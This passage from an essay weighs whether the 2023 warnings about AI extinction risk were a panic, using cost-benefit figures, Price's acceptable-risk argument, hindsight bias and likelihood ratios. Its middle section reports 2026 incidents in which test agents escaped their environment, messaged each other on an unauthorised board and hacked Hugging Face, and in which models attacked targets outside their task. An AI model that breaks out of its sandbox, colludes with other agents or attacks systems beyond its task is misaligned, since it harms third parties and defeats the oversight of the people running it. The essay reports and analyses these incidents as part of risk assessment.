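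The calculation ignores people outside the United States and future generations, and including them would make precautions look more worthwhile. It also ignores lives that AI might save through better medicine, which would be lost if AI were delayed. The value of $13 million suits small changes in risk, and nobody could spend $65 trillion, more than twice what the American economy produces in a year. Medians may also be the wrong figures to use, because expected deaths depend on the average estimate. A few very large estimates can raise the average above the median, but the people who give them may be the least reliable.

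The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He takes commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very rough upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. Dismissing a warning about extinction therefore requires near certainty that it is false. Nature's editors could not have had that certainty, so by this standard they were close to reckless.

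Price's principle is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it does not determine how much we should sacrifice to reduce it. He recognises that a large enough imagined disaster might seem to justify banning almost anything, and replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. His reply relies on estimates that sceptics dispute. His example of the space shuttle Challenger shows how far apart such estimates can be. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times and two were lost, so the engineers were about right. AI has no comparable record that could settle the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts.

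Attention and stated concern are even harder to put a value on than money and delay. The 2023 reaction consisted of a lot of talk, modest spending and very little compulsion. Goode regards laws that suspend ordinary constitutional protections as a clue to panic, and no government came close to passing such laws. The main binding step in the United States was an order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. A critic who thinks the reaction was excessive would find better evidence in the headlines than in the laws.

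### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

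METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published that month, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

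Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute provided some independent evidence in September, when it reported on simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, with its protections against hacking switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent of runs.

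These incidents bear on the warnings of 2023 because campaigners had predicted this general kind of behaviour. AI systems ignored limits people had set, worked together in ways nobody intended, and took a harmful intermediate step because it helped them with their task. Sceptics who had said that AI would never act of its own accord now need to explain these incidents.

But the incidents were far less serious than extinction. The agents hacked during tests of their hacking, and the companies had made ordinary mistakes when setting up the tests. Nothing in METR's conclusions suggests that the agents wanted power or hated people, and nobody reported any deaths. Swoboda and colleagues discuss the argument that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, so we should work on those failings instead of doomsday scenarios. They answer that the argument becomes trivially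 true if every accident counts as a human failing, and that we would still have to study the scenarios to know which failings matter.

Another argument is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous system. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether humans would not notice such a machine and turn it off. In July 2026 people did notice an attack and OpenAI acted, which supports him. However, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company running the agents did not identify them as the likely attackers until a week after it ended. That delay would matter more with a system able to do greater damage.

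A likelihood ratio can show how much the incidents should change someone's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that break-ins like these were 80 percent likely by 2026 if advanced AI will be very hard to control, and 40 percent likely if it will not, giving a ratio of 2. If the extinction risk comes entirely from the first case, a 0.38 percent estimate should rise to about 0.76 percent and a 3 percent estimate to about 6 percent. A sceptic who had always expected companies to run careless tests would put the ratio nearer 1 and barely change their estimate. This fits the 2023 discussion between worried forecasters and sceptics, in which no near-term question seemed likely to bring their estimates much closer together.

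### Judging 2023 by what people knew

Concluding that the people who warned about AI in 2023 have been proved right risks hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, told some of them how it had ended, and asked them all how likely each outcome had been. Those who had been told an ending judged it more likely than those who had not.

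Hindsight can also make a reaction look more foolish than it was. Garland describes how, six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, journalists asked several experts on moral panics about the response. The experts refused to call it a panic, although they agreed that it fitted the model in most respects. Garland suspects that they held back mainly out of respect for the victims. Six years later, when no comparable attack had followed and fear had faded, books calling it a panic began to appear. Similarly, a writer in the calm of early 2025 would have found it easier to call the 2023 reaction to AI a panic than a writer in September 2026.

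A fair judgement has to use the evidence people had at the time. In the spring of 2023 they had a capable new model, a test in which it had proved ineffective at copying itself, and expert estimates of the risk ranging from almost nothing to 10 percent or more. On this evidence, a warning that GPT-4 itself might escape and kill people was unjustified, and the break-ins of 2026 do not change that. A warning that later systems might be hard to control was reasonable, and would have been even without the break-ins.

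We can still use later events to judge whose methods worked, provided that the predictions were definite enough to check. The superforecasters' estimates of progress in AI were too low, which is a reason to trust their 0.38 percent a little less. But most of the public warnings named no date and no kind of accident, so it is hard to say how well they predicted the summer of 2026. The break-ins also do not show that the pause would have helped. It would have ended nearly three years before the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody knows whether the safety protocols the signatories wanted would have covered tests of this kind.
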